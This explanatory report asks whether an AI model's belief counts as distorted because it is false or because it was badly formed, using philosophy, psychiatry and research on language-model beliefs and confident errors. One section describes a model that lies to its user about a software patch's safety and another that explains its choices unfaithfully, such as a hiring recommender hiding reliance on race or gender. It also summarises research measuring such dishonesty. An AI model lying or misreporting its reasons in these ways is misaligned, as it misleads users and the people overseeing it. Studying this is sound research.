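# Distorted belief in AI systems: defined by falsehood or by how the belief was formed

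## What it means to say that a model believes something

To answer questions, write software or advise on decisions, a language model has to treat some things as true and others as false, and it can get them wrong. For example, it may treat a harmful drug as harmless. It may also form a view through a faulty process, such as settling on an answer and then finding reasons for it, though a view formed this way can still be right. Both failures can be called "distorted" belief, but they need different definitions.

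A belief is distorted under the content-based definition because it is false or inaccurate, and under the process-based definition because of how the model formed or kept it, whether or not it is true.

The choice between these definitions matters for anyone trying to find distorted beliefs by examining a model's internals. Engineers can copy every number inside a language model, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Those numbers might be enough to show that a belief was formed badly. It is less obvious that they could show that a belief is false, since the truth of a belief that a drug is harmless, for example, depends on the drug. Under either definition, the model must first contain something that deserves to be called a belief.

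### The parts of a model

A language model is a large neural network. Training determines its weights, usually billions of numbers, which stay fixed while people use the model. The model splits input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and transforms those lists layer by layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. The model uses the last of them to compute a probability for each possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

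A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations alone, without access to the text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), compares this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain of thought helps produce the answer. It also appears to explain the answer, but the explanation does not always match the model's internal computation.

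### When an internal state counts as a belief

In this report, a belief is an internal state that represents a claim as true and that the model uses in reasoning and action. A belief can come in degrees, called credences, which are probabilities from 0 to 1.

Some critics deny that language models could have beliefs, because the models only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its method. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people track the truth at least some of the time. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether it does needs to be investigated, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation inside a model should meet to count as belief-like.

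Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the representation be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone leaves too many candidates, because on a list of settled facts a property such as "true and easy to verify online" picks out the same sentences as truth. Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to fit together. A model with high credence that the cup is to the right of the dog should have the same credence that the dog is to the left of the cup, and low credence in the denial of either. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for the researchers' benefit, since a model could track the truth piecemeal, in a way no single method would find.

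The last standard, use, requires the model to use the representation when it produces its output. If researchers shifted the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then told someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief.

The accuracy standard fits a little awkwardly with the study of distorted belief, because it requires a model to be mostly right to have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They grant that this may be more appealing as pure philosophy, but they rejected it as too hard to test, because it is unclear which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. Their standard applies only to easy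 questions, so a model can meet it and still hold many false beliefs about harder ones. But if a model were wrong about nearly everything, there would be little point, on their account, in crediting it with beliefs.

All four standards are matters of degree, and real cases meet them only in part. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on invented documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but it could also identify the law as an error when they asked it to criticise a text.

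The best recent evidence that models have something like beliefs comes from their behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they made sixteen separate requests, three for some kind of probability and thirteen for a decision. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the responses and tested whether it could predict the rest. The predictions ranked the responses correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, but did much worse for weak ones. In the best models, one plainly stated probability provided more than 90 per cent of that predictive power.

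These results concern coherence and use. They do not show where in the network the number is represented, and Smolin and Wilder do not try to settle whether it should be called a "belief". Evidence from activations is less clear-cut. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence among the probabilities that probes produce, and treats them as estimates of a credence rather than direct measurements.

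Smolin and Wilder examined how much a model's belief depends on its weights and how much on a particular run. They had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which stretch of reasoning the model was continuing. So some beliefs are lasting products of training, while others form during a run and disappear when it ends.

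Other researchers study what a model writes without examining its internals. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures belief entrenchment by how well a model's starting view predicts its later change of view. The paper refers only to "expressed belief", which a second model scores between 0 and 1 by reading what the first one wrote. This is a sensible way to study patterns in what models write, but it cannot by itself show whether a distortion would be detectable in a model's internals.

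### A software patch and four kinds of belief

Suppose a model has to judge whether a software patch, a small change to a program, is safe to install. It starts with a credence of 0.8 that the patch is safe. A test passes with probability 0.8 if the patch is safe and 0.2 if it is not.

Bayes' rule gives the credence the model should end with. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states it in terms of odds, where the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A starting credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. A failed test has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, which lowers the odds to 1 to 1 and the credence to 0.5. A passed test has a ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 16 to 1 and the credence to 0.94.

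Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the ratio is the weight of the evidence. A model that gives bad news half this weight would multiply its odds after a failed test by 1/2, the square root of 1/4, and end at 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67.

A credence is not simply true or false, but we can count any credence above one half that the patch is safe as a belief that it is safe. This simplification gives four cases.

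| | Patch is safe: belief true | Patch is unsafe: belief false |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** (test passed, full weight) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Faulty process** (test failed, half weight) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The beliefs in the right-hand column are distorted under the content-based definition, and those in the bottom row are distorted under the process-based definition. The two definitions give different results for the top-right and bottom-left cells. In the top right, a model that made no mistake is nearly certain of something false, and it is further from the truth than the model in the cell below, which mishandled a failed test. In the bottom left, the careless model's 0.67 is closer to the truth than the 0.5 that Bayes' rule would have given.

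The second case is not a fluke either. If 80 of every 100 patches are safe, 16 of the safe ones and 16 of the 20 unsafe ones will fail the test. Among these 32 patches, discounting the result brings the model's estimate nearer to the truth for the safe ones and takes it further away for the unsafe ones. The habit shows only in the long run, when half of the patches that the model rates at 0.67 turn out to be safe, rather than two thirds.

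Using Bayes' rule as the standard is itself a choice. It suits those who hold that the laws of probability govern rational belief, a position that the entry *Bayes' Theorem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to subjectivists. The rule also takes the starting credence as given. If the model had reached its 0.8 by wishful thinking and then updated perfectly, it would still be in the top row, but a stricter process-based definition would move it down.

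### Distortion, lying and unfaithful explanation

The table covers what the model believes but not what it says. Suppose that after the failed test the model correctly settles on 0.5, then assures its user that the patch is almost certainly safe. The belief is fine, but the assurance is a lie as *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines it, which is a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. It would be a lie even if the patch turned out to be safe. As *The Definition of Lying and Deception* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a lie must be a statement the speaker believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. A false statement may also be an honest error rather than a lie, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that jokes,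 fiction and role play can contain falsehoods that are not lies.

Ren and colleagues measured accuracy and honesty separately. They asked models neutral questions to establish what the models believed, then gave them a motive to say otherwise. Among models of early 2025, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but were no more honest.

An unfaithful explanation misreports the speaker's reasons. For example, the careless model might accurately report its credence as 0.67 but explain that this particular test is unreliable, when in fact it would have played down any bad news. Herrmann and Levinstein worry about a more serious case, in which a model recommends job candidates partly by race or gender and gives respectable-sounding reasons for its choice. An unfaithful explanation does not prove that the belief is distorted, since a model could weigh its evidence perfectly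 and then misdescribe how it reached its conclusion.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a model holds a false belief or misreports what it believes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that a decision maker may hold inaccurate beliefs in good faith, while a model may state probabilities other than those it acts on. When they compared stated probabilities with decisions on medical diagnosis tasks, they found a real but small mismatch in the strongest models. Even a plain contradiction may not be a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the instructions had changed what it believed.

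### What internals alone could settle

The same-internals test defines what it means for a property to be checkable from internals alone. If two systems could have identical internals but differ in some property, then examining the internals alone cannot determine whether a system has that property. Philosophers call the underlying idea supervenience. The entry *Supervenience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these depend only on how the paint is arranged. But who painted a picture is a fact about its history, so even a perfect inspection of the canvas could not settle it.

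The top row of the table is a case of the same kind. Two copies of the model could have identical internals and each have a credence of 0.94 that the patch it is evaluating is safe. If one patch is safe and the other is unsafe but happened to pass, the first copy's belief is true and the second's is false.

The test concerns what is possible in principle, so a property may pass even if no one can yet read it. If a property fails, no probe is guaranteed to read it correctly, but the property may still leave traces that let a probe guess right more often than chance.

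An investigator's level of access also matters. At the most limited level, the investigator has only a snapshot, meaning the model's weights and its activations from one run. The second level adds the input to that run, here the report of the failed test. The third also lets the investigator run the model again on altered inputs, or change its activations and observe the effect.

A complete snapshot of a model's activations normally contains the information in its input already, although a probe that reads a small part of the snapshot may not be able to use that information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard models of the current type, two different inputs almost never produce the same activations. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two inputs with the same activations. The paper's algorithm rebuilds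 the exact input from a single layer's activations, provided it has them for every position in the text. Recovering the input from the last position alone is possible in principle, but an efficient method is left to future work. Deliberate engineering choices, such as rounding the numbers coarsely, can break the guarantee. The algorithm recovers only the text, so it cannot establish facts about the world, such as whether the test really failed as the text reports.

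Rerunning a model can show how it responds to evidence it didn't see in the original run. An investigator can start the model from the same credence twice, showing it a passed test in one run and a failed test in the other. The two results should move its odds that the patch is safe by a factor of four in opposite directions. The careless model raises its odds from 4 to 16 after the passed test, but after the failed test it lowers them only from 4 to 2, when it should lower them to 1. In principle, anyone with the weights could work this out, because the weights fix how the model would respond to every input, but in practice someone has to run the model. The investigator doesn't need to know whether the patch is safe to detect this uneven response.

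## Defining distortion by whether the belief is false

The simplest content-based definition counts a belief as distorted if and only if it is false. The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett start from this idea in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), where they examine whether natural selection could ever favour misbeliefs. They define a "misbelief" as a false belief, or at least one that is not correct in every particular.

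McKay and Dennett count any false belief as a misbelief, however the person came to hold it. Someone who believes a skilful liar has a misbelief, and so does a man in one of their examples who became convinced, after a motorcycle accident, that he was dead. They then divide misbeliefs into those that come from a breakdown in the process of forming beliefs and those that arise while it works normally. They point out that even a reasoner who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would often hold misbeliefs, because nobody has complete information.

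### Four versions of the definition

Defining distortion as falsehood does not distinguish between tentative and confident false beliefs. A narrower definition requires the belief to be both false and held with high confidence.

Two other versions apply to sets of beliefs. A set may be systematically off in one direction, as when a forecaster's estimates of the chance of rain are too high on average. Or it may be badly calibrated, which means that the credences do not match how often the claims are true. Of the claims that a well-calibrated model holds at 0.7, about 70 per cent are true. A set can be badly calibrated without being systematically off in one direction, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model holds half of its claims at 0.9, and 80 per cent of those are true, while it holds the other half at 0.1, and 20 per cent of those are true. Its average credence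 of 0.5 matches the overall share of claims that are true, but every one of its credences is too extreme.

The four versions can classify the same model differently. Suppose three models each judge the 100 software patches from the earlier example, of which 80 are safe. The first tests every patch and updates correctly, so its credence that a patch is safe ends at 0.94 for the 68 that pass and 0.5 for the 32 that fail. The second gives failed tests half their proper weight, so it ends at 0.67 for those 32. The third runs no tests and keeps a credence of 0.8 for every patch. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy on which lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

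| Model | False beliefs | False beliefs held above 0.9 | Average credence (0.80 is correct) | Calibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, updates correctly | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | Exact | 0.118 |
| Tests, discounts failures | 20 | 4 | 0.85 | Too high on 32 patches | 0.127 |
| Runs no tests | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | Exact | 0.160 |

The model that runs no tests does badly only on the plainest version of the definition, accuracy. It has the worst accuracy score because it has learned nothing about any particular patch, but it makes no confident errors, is biased in neither direction and is perfectly calibrated. The model that did everything right holds four confident false beliefs. Defining distortion as confident error seems to get this backwards, because the careful model then counts as distorted and the model that runs no tests doesn't.

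Direction and calibration apply only to collections of beliefs. If the second model gives a particular patch a credence of 0.67, that single credence is neither well nor badly calibrated. A definition that calls a single belief distorted because of its content therefore has to require that the belief be false, and may also require that it be held with confidence.

### Confident error in language models

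Some AI researchers already use the confident-error version. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the word "delusion" from psychiatry and defines a model's delusion as a hallucination held with high belief. In this field, a hallucination is a plausible but factually wrong output.

They tested a range of open models on two question collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and estimated how strongly each model believed its answers. They made separate estimates from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, from how often it repeated the answer over several attempts, and from asking it about its confidence. They counted a wrong answer as a delusion if its belief score was above the average for the model's correct answers on the same collection.

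On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 got 39.8 per cent of the questions wrong. Between 20.8 and 77.8 per cent of those errors were delusions, depending on how the researchers measured belief. The 72-billion-weight version got 24.7 per cent wrong, and between 23.4 and 71.9 per cent of its errors were delusions. The larger model made fewer mistakes but was not much less confident in the ones it made. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rates matter less now than the method.

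With ranges that wide, the number of delusions depends heavily on how belief is measured. When a small Mistral model was asked about its confidence in one particular way, 92 per cent of its errors came out above the threshold. This is probably because the model tends to report high confidence in everything, not because it firmly believed nearly all of its errors.

The threshold is also questionable. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 500 questions with a credence of 0.9 and another 500 with 0.7 will get 50 of the first group wrong and 150 of the second. Its average credence on correct answers is 0.81, so the 50 errors at 0.9 count as delusions, and they make up a quarter of its errors. Xu and colleagues found shares of 21 to 32 per cent on TriviaQA when they measured belief by word probabilities. A share of that size is not, by itself, a sign of abnormal conviction.

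Their follow-up experiments are better evidence that the category is real. When invited to decline questions they could not answer, models declined less often where they had a delusion than where they had an ordinary hallucination. The researchers then trained models further on examples that replaced wrong answers with "I don't know", and delusions survived more often than ordinary hallucinations. Models also stuck to their delusions more often when asked to reconsider. But we should expect all of this of any strongly held belief. The researchers compared confident errors with less confident ones, and a correct answer held with the same confidence might be just as hard to change.

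A request to reconsider supplies no new evidence, so a model that keeps its answer is not necessarily being stubborn. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues did supply evidence, giving the models 20 relevant passages with each question. Delusions fell by 65 per cent and ordinary hallucinations by 68 per cent in Meta's Llama 3.1. In the small Mistral model, delusions fell by 72 per cent and ordinary hallucinations by 55 per cent. "Delusion" is therefore a rather misleading name for these errors, since a psychiatric delusion typically survives contrary evidence, while the passages reduced these errors about as much as they reduced ordinary hallucinations.

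A confident wrong answer may not reflect a false belief. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. Someone who scored only the output could therefore mistake a wrong answer for a distorted belief.

### The delusion that happens to be true

Psychiatrists have argued for more than a century over whether a delusion has to be false. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 (2013), describes delusions in two ways, only one of which requires falsehood. Its glossary calls a delusion "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality", which the person maintains despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. Under this definition, the belief must be false and must also come from faulty inference.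 The manual's description of the features of psychotic disorders instead calls delusions "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

The disagreement dates back to at least 1913, when the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers listed wrong or impossible content among the usual marks of delusion, along with certainty and resistance to correction. Yet he also thought it "superficial and wrong" to define delusions simply as false beliefs that nobody can correct. The entry on delusion in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes both passages.

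The main argument against requiring falsehood is that a delusion could turn out to be true. Max Coltheart, a cognitive scientist, gives a case in a commentary published alongside McKay and Dennett's article. A man tells his psychiatrist that his wife is having an affair with someone at her office. His reasons are that she wears a different dress every day, puts on her make-up carefully, and sometimes phones to say she has to stay an hour late, and then comes home an hour late. He has hidden outside her workplace several times, including every day for one week, and has only seen her leave alone. He concludes that the other man must have been away that week. His children tell him his reasons are flimsy, but he does not change his mind.

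Some years later the psychiatrist learns that the wife was having an affair with that man at the time. Coltheart denies that this makes the diagnosis a mistake. The psychiatrist called the belief a delusion because the husband had no good grounds for it and would not give it up, and the discovery of the affair changes neither fact. If the belief was a delusion before the discovery, it was a delusion all along, so a delusion can be true. Coltheart adds that if delusions had to be false, a psychiatrist would need to investigate the wife before deciding whether the husband needed treatment.

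Many philosophers accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) mentions other delusions that may happen to be true, such as the belief that one is an unappreciated genius or that a neighbour is a terrorist. It says they are delusions because they resist counterevidence. McKay and Dennett accept the point too, but keep their definition. They reply that the husband has a delusion but not a misbelief, since truth is the critical feature for misbelief, "simply by (our) definition".

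That reply is consistent, but it has a drawback, which they had partly acknowledged in the article itself. They write that true and false beliefs without good grounds "may well be produced in much the same way", and they set the true ones aside to keep the discussion manageable. So a researcher who studied only misbeliefs would miss the products of the same faulty mechanism that happened to be true.

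A defender of the content-based definition could answer that the husband still has many false beliefs, such as that the other man was away that week and that a change of dress is a sign of adultery. This answer works in most realistic cases, because a badly formed belief usually comes with false ones, but it does not work if the other man really was away. The belief about the dresses is false only in the sense that dresses are poor evidence of an affair, and anyone who counts that as the distortion is already judging how the husband reasoned. If the husband's belief about his wife is distorted, then a belief does not have to be false to be distorted.

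### Whether misleading evidence distorts a belief

Falsehood may also not be enough to make a belief distorted. The psychologist Brendan Maher thought that even clinical delusions could be reasonable responses to very strange experiences. Someone who looks at her father and feels none of the usual familiarity might sensibly wonder whether he is an impostor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one difficulty for Maher is that other people seem to have the same brain damage, and plausibly the same experience, without forming the delusion.

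The belief that the sun goes round the earth is a less contested example of sound reasoning that ended in error. People long ago watched the sun cross the sky and based their belief on what they saw. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses this example to criticise the philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard. According to the review, Kelly is committed to the following argument.

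1. A belief is biased if it departs systematically from a genuine norm.
2. Truth, or accuracy, is a genuine norm for beliefs.
3. Misleading evidence leads people away from the truth systematically, because it keeps pointing them the same wrong way.
4. So people who follow misleading evidence have biased beliefs, at least by the norm of accuracy, however well those beliefs fit the evidence.

The review argues in the other direction, from the example to the norm.

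1. People who thought that the sun circled the earth had fitted their belief to their evidence.
2. Nobody is biased merely for doing that, even if the evidence is misleading.
3. Their belief was nevertheless false, and not through a random slip.
4. So a systematic departure from the truth is not enough for bias, and accuracy is not a genuine norm of the kind that Kelly's account needs.

The review explains the role of accuracy using internalism about justification, the view that whether a belief is justified depends on things available from the believer's own perspective. Internalists can say that truth is the aim of belief, while the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. Similarly, a doctor aims to cure patients, but a doctor who gives the right treatment has not broken a rule of medicine if the patient dies.

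Both sides agree that the ancients who watched the sun reasoned well but were wrong. They disagree about whether being wrong itself violates a norm. Kelly has a possible defence, because the book distinguishes a critical sense of "biased" from an innocent one. A coin can be biased in the innocent sense, since nobody would criticise it. If accuracy is a standard for beliefs in the way that landing heads half the time is a standard for coins, then the old belief about the sun was biased in that sense too. The review considers a similar defence of Kelly's treatment of logical mistakes and rejects it because people do criticise invalid arguments. But hardly anyone criticises the ancients for trusting their eyes, so the defence looks stronger here.

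Defining distortion as false belief suits machines quite well. McKay and Dennett imagine a computer that solves physics problems using Newton's laws. Given a problem about an apple moving near the speed of light, the program runs smoothly and produces a wrong answer. The answer is wrong whether or not the designer meant the program to handle such problems, but on their account it is a malfunction only if the designer did.

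Something similar can happen when a language model learns from bad data. Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about fictional entities and mixed wrong answers into the training material. Delusions increased faster when the wrong answers agreed with one another than when they differed. Trusting consistent testimony more than inconsistent testimony is sensible, but here it led to confident error. Some delusions appeared even when no wrong answers were added. On average, each of these had 27 similar questions in the training data whose correct answer was the one the model wrongly gave. When the researchers removed very similar examples and retrained the model, delusions fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers.

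The repair in that experiment was to the data. That is a good reason not to treat falsehood as sufficient for distortion, if "distortion" is meant to suggest that something is wrong with the believer. A false belief shows that something went wrong, but the cause could be the model's reasoning, the evidence, or luck, as with the four unsafe patches that passed their tests.

### Scoring beliefs with and without the answers

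For many practical purposes, the source of an error does not matter. A patient who takes a dangerous drug because a model judged it harmless is in just as much danger if the model reasoned well. Only the content-based definition counts the model's belief in this case as distorted.

False beliefs are not always harmful. McKay and Dennett describe a study from the late 1980s of men with AIDS, in which those who most realistically accepted that they would die typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and several other predictors of death. Other contributors to the same volume doubt that such illusions help in general, and one asks whether anyone would want an overconfident pilot in rough weather. False beliefs seldom seem to help the person who holds them, and a model's false beliefs mostly affect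 other people anyway.

The definition is also easy to apply when someone already has the correct answers. Xu and colleagues could sort a model's responses into right and wrong without deciding how the model should have reasoned. This is an advantage because specialists still disagree about whether a person who believes her father is an impostor is reasoning badly.

This definition is hard to apply because someone must already have the answers. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination in language models, first defines F(q), the set of all canonical responses to a question q, and then defines hallucination by reference to that set. For a trivia question, F(q) is a short list that somebody has checked. For a forecast, nobody has it until the event, and for many questions in medicine or policy, nobody has it at all. Examining the model does not supply the missing answers,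 because truth fails the same-internals test.

Psychiatry has the same problem. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some delusions are impossible to refute in practice, so it is unclear what would count as the "proof" mentioned in the DSM-5 glossary. For value judgments, the glossary drops the requirement that the belief be demonstrably false and requires only that the judgment be "so extreme as to defy credibility". That standard depends on what other people find believable, so a true but unpopular judgment could be classed as a delusion.

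Researchers can be mistaken about whether a belief is false. Most people rate themselves as better-than-average drivers, including people hospitalized after accidents, and McKay and Dennett cite this among their examples of positive illusions. Edward Cokely and Adam Feltz, in another of the published commentaries, object that a very small number of drivers cause the vast majority of accidents. If so, those few drivers pull the average down, most drivers really are better than average, and most people who believe this about themselves may be right. McKay and Dennett concede this about driving but reply that the effect also appears for traits that are evenly spread around the average.

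Mistaken views about what is true don't refute the content-based definition, because it depends on what is actually true. But anyone applying it can only check beliefs against what is accepted as true, which may be wrong. An examiner in 1400 who scored beliefs against the best astronomy of the day would have marked "the earth goes round the sun" as an error, and as a delusion if the believer was sure of it.

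## Defining distortion by how the belief was formed

The examiner in 1400 had no way to find out that the earth goes round the sun, but could have asked people who believed it why they did. Under the process-based definition, whether their belief was distorted depends on those reasons, not on whether it was true.

People often judge a belief by how it was formed. Plato suggested that true courage is most likely to be found among philosophers. In an extract in Princeton Alumni Weekly from his book on bias, Thomas Kelly remarks that we might expect this kind of answer from a philosopher and from nobody else. Readers suspect Plato of bias before looking into who is brave, and their suspicion could be correct even if philosophers turned out to be very brave.

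The definition is incomplete until it specifies what makes a process faulty. A process might be faulty because it departs systematically from a norm, tends to produce false beliefs, or responds to something other than the evidence. Wishful thinking is faulty for all of these reasons, but in harder cases a process can be faulty by one of these standards and not by another.

### Departing from a norm

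The modern uses of "bias" go back to lawn bowls. In the 1500s, makers weighted one side of each ball so that it curved instead of rolling straight. Kelly's account of bias as a systematic departure from a norm is close to this original meaning.

The definition this account gives depends on the norm. If the norm is truth, the definition is content-based, which is why the ancients who watched the sun looked biased, but if the norm is that beliefs should fit the evidence, the definition is process-based. The norm can also vary with a person's role. In an example from the book, a judge who is convinced before the trial that the defendant is guilty counts as biased, but a witness who saw the crime does not.

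Kelly separates biased processes from biased outcomes and allows that either can occur without the other. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse gives an example of each. In the first, a pollster who wants to measure national opinion interviews people from only one small Californian city. The process is biased, but the outcome is unbiased because the city happens to be perfectly representative of the country. In the second, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for a randomly generated description of the philosopher's own work. The process is unbiased, but the description greatly exaggerates the work's importance. The poll resembles the case of the model that mishandled a failed test on a patch that was safe anyway, and the flattering description resembles the well-founded belief that an unsafe patch was safe.

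The main objection is that many systematic departures from norms don't look like bias. Kelly himself considers people who always make the same mistake in long division, or always mispronounce certain words. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, gives the example of saying "girdle" for "Gödel". A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds the example of an incompetent basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul wrongly, but favours neither team because he does so equally often against both.

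Kelly replies that his account is an explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a loose concept with a sharper one. An explication may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answers that calling every habitual logical error a bias is a serious departure.

A better reply uses another of Kelly's ideas, that biases typically break a symmetry by treating like cases differently. He doesn't think this is always wrong, since a donkey between two identical bales of hay has to choose one or starve. But the idea helps separate bias from incompetence. The careless model in the patch example gives passed tests full weight and failed tests half weight, so it leans towards "safe". A model that gave both results half weight would end at 0.89 after a pass and 0.67 after a failure. It would also be mishandling its evidence, but without favouring good news.

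The long-division objection matters less for a definition of distortion than for a definition of bias, because we can sensibly say that someone who always divides wrongly has badly formed beliefs about the answers. But "distorted" then covers both incompetence and partiality, which may need different remedies.

*Philosophical Studies* published an exchange about the book in 2025. Kelly handles counterexamples by distinguishing a critical sense of "bias" from an innocent one. In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), Berker argues that the distinction doesn't resolve them, and doubts that the word has an innocent sense at all. If Berker is right, Kelly cannot set awkward cases aside as biased only in the innocent sense, the way a coin is. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not every neutral use of the word is a misuse. His reply to the philosopher Daniel Greco has little bearing on the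 definition, since it mostly concerns introspection and the need for more empirical research.

Berker's objection is a problem for a theory of what "bias" means. It is less of a problem for someone defining distorted belief, who can stipulate that the relevant norm is fitting the evidence. But that norm still needs explaining, and the other two answers can be read as attempts to explain it.

### Tending to produce false beliefs

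In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates the motivation for this view with a man called Arthur, who justifiably believes two claims from which a third follows. Arthur therefore has excellent grounds for the third claim, but he believes it only because he hopes it is true, so his belief is unjustified.

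Goldman's examples of faulty processes include wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalisation. He argued that their common feature is that they often lead to error. He left vague how reliable a process has to be, though presumably it must be right much more than half the time.

For an inferred belief to be justified, reliabilism also requires the beliefs it was inferred from to be justified. It therefore supports the stricter kind of process-based definition, which covers the whole history of a belief and not just the latest step.

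Reliabilism also makes the process-based definition depend on truth. A single false belief does not show that a process is faulty, but the process counts as faulty if too many of the beliefs it produces are false. An investigator could therefore assess a belief without knowing whether it is true, but would need to know the correct answers to many similar questions.

Two thought experiments suggest that being reliable is different from reasoning well. In the first, the philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman comes to believe through this power that the President is in New York, and his belief seems unjustified even though the process behind it is reliable. In the second, a demon gives everyone false perceptions that are indistinguishable from ours. The victims form beliefs unreliably, but they seem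 to reason as well as we do.

One reliabilist reply is that people judge beliefs using mental lists of good and bad processes, based on how well those processes work in the actual world. Perception is on the good list, so we consider the demon's victims justified. Clairvoyance resembles extrasensory perception, which is on the bad list, so we consider Norman unjustified. This may explain our reactions without showing that they are right. Other philosophers deny that the victims' beliefs are justified.

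A model that receives only forged test reports is in much the same position as the demon's victims. It will often be wrong, even though it handles the reports exactly as it would handle genuine ones. If calling a belief distorted is meant to identify a fault in the believer, distortion should not be measured by how often the believer's surroundings lead it into error.

Even when everyone agrees about the surroundings, reliabilists also have to explain which type of process to assess. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events that led to this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process can be reliable, and these events belong to countless types, including forming a belief by sight,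 identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ widely in reliability, so whether the belief counts as reliably formed can depend on which type is chosen.

The patch example has the same problem. The careless model believes that all 100 patches are safe, and it is right about 80 of them, made up of 64 of the 68 that passed their tests and only 16 of the 32 that failed. The process behind its belief about a failed patch is therefore 80 per cent reliable if its type is "judging a patch", but 50 per cent reliable if its type is "judging a patch that failed its tests".

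Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must follow a principle rather than pick process types case by case, it must give plausible verdicts, and it must not tacitly rely on another theory of justification. The last requirement rules out sorting processes into "based on adequate evidence" and "based on inadequate evidence", because justification would then depend entirely on the quality of the evidence.

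They argue that everyday categories are too broad to work. A quick glance justifies the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about exactly how many leaves it has. Scientific categories don't single out one type either, since the same event may be an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

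One proposed solution, from a 2019 article by the philosopher Jack Lyons, is to classify cognitive processes by their algorithm and its parameters. This looks promising for language models because engineers know both exactly, but a model uses the same weights for arithmetic, translation and flattery. If these all count as one process, the type is far too broad. To divide it, researchers would have to identify smaller processes inside the network, and they would again need a principle for deciding where one ends and another begins.

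### Responding to something other than the evidence

Perhaps wishful thinking is faulty because a wish is not evidence. On this view, a process is faulty when a wish, a reward or a suggestion influences the belief instead of, or as well as, the evidence. The view gives the right result for the jealous husband whose delusion was true, and it does not require calculating a success rate. In the patch example, the fault under this view is whatever moves the model from 0.5, which the evidence supports, to 0.67.

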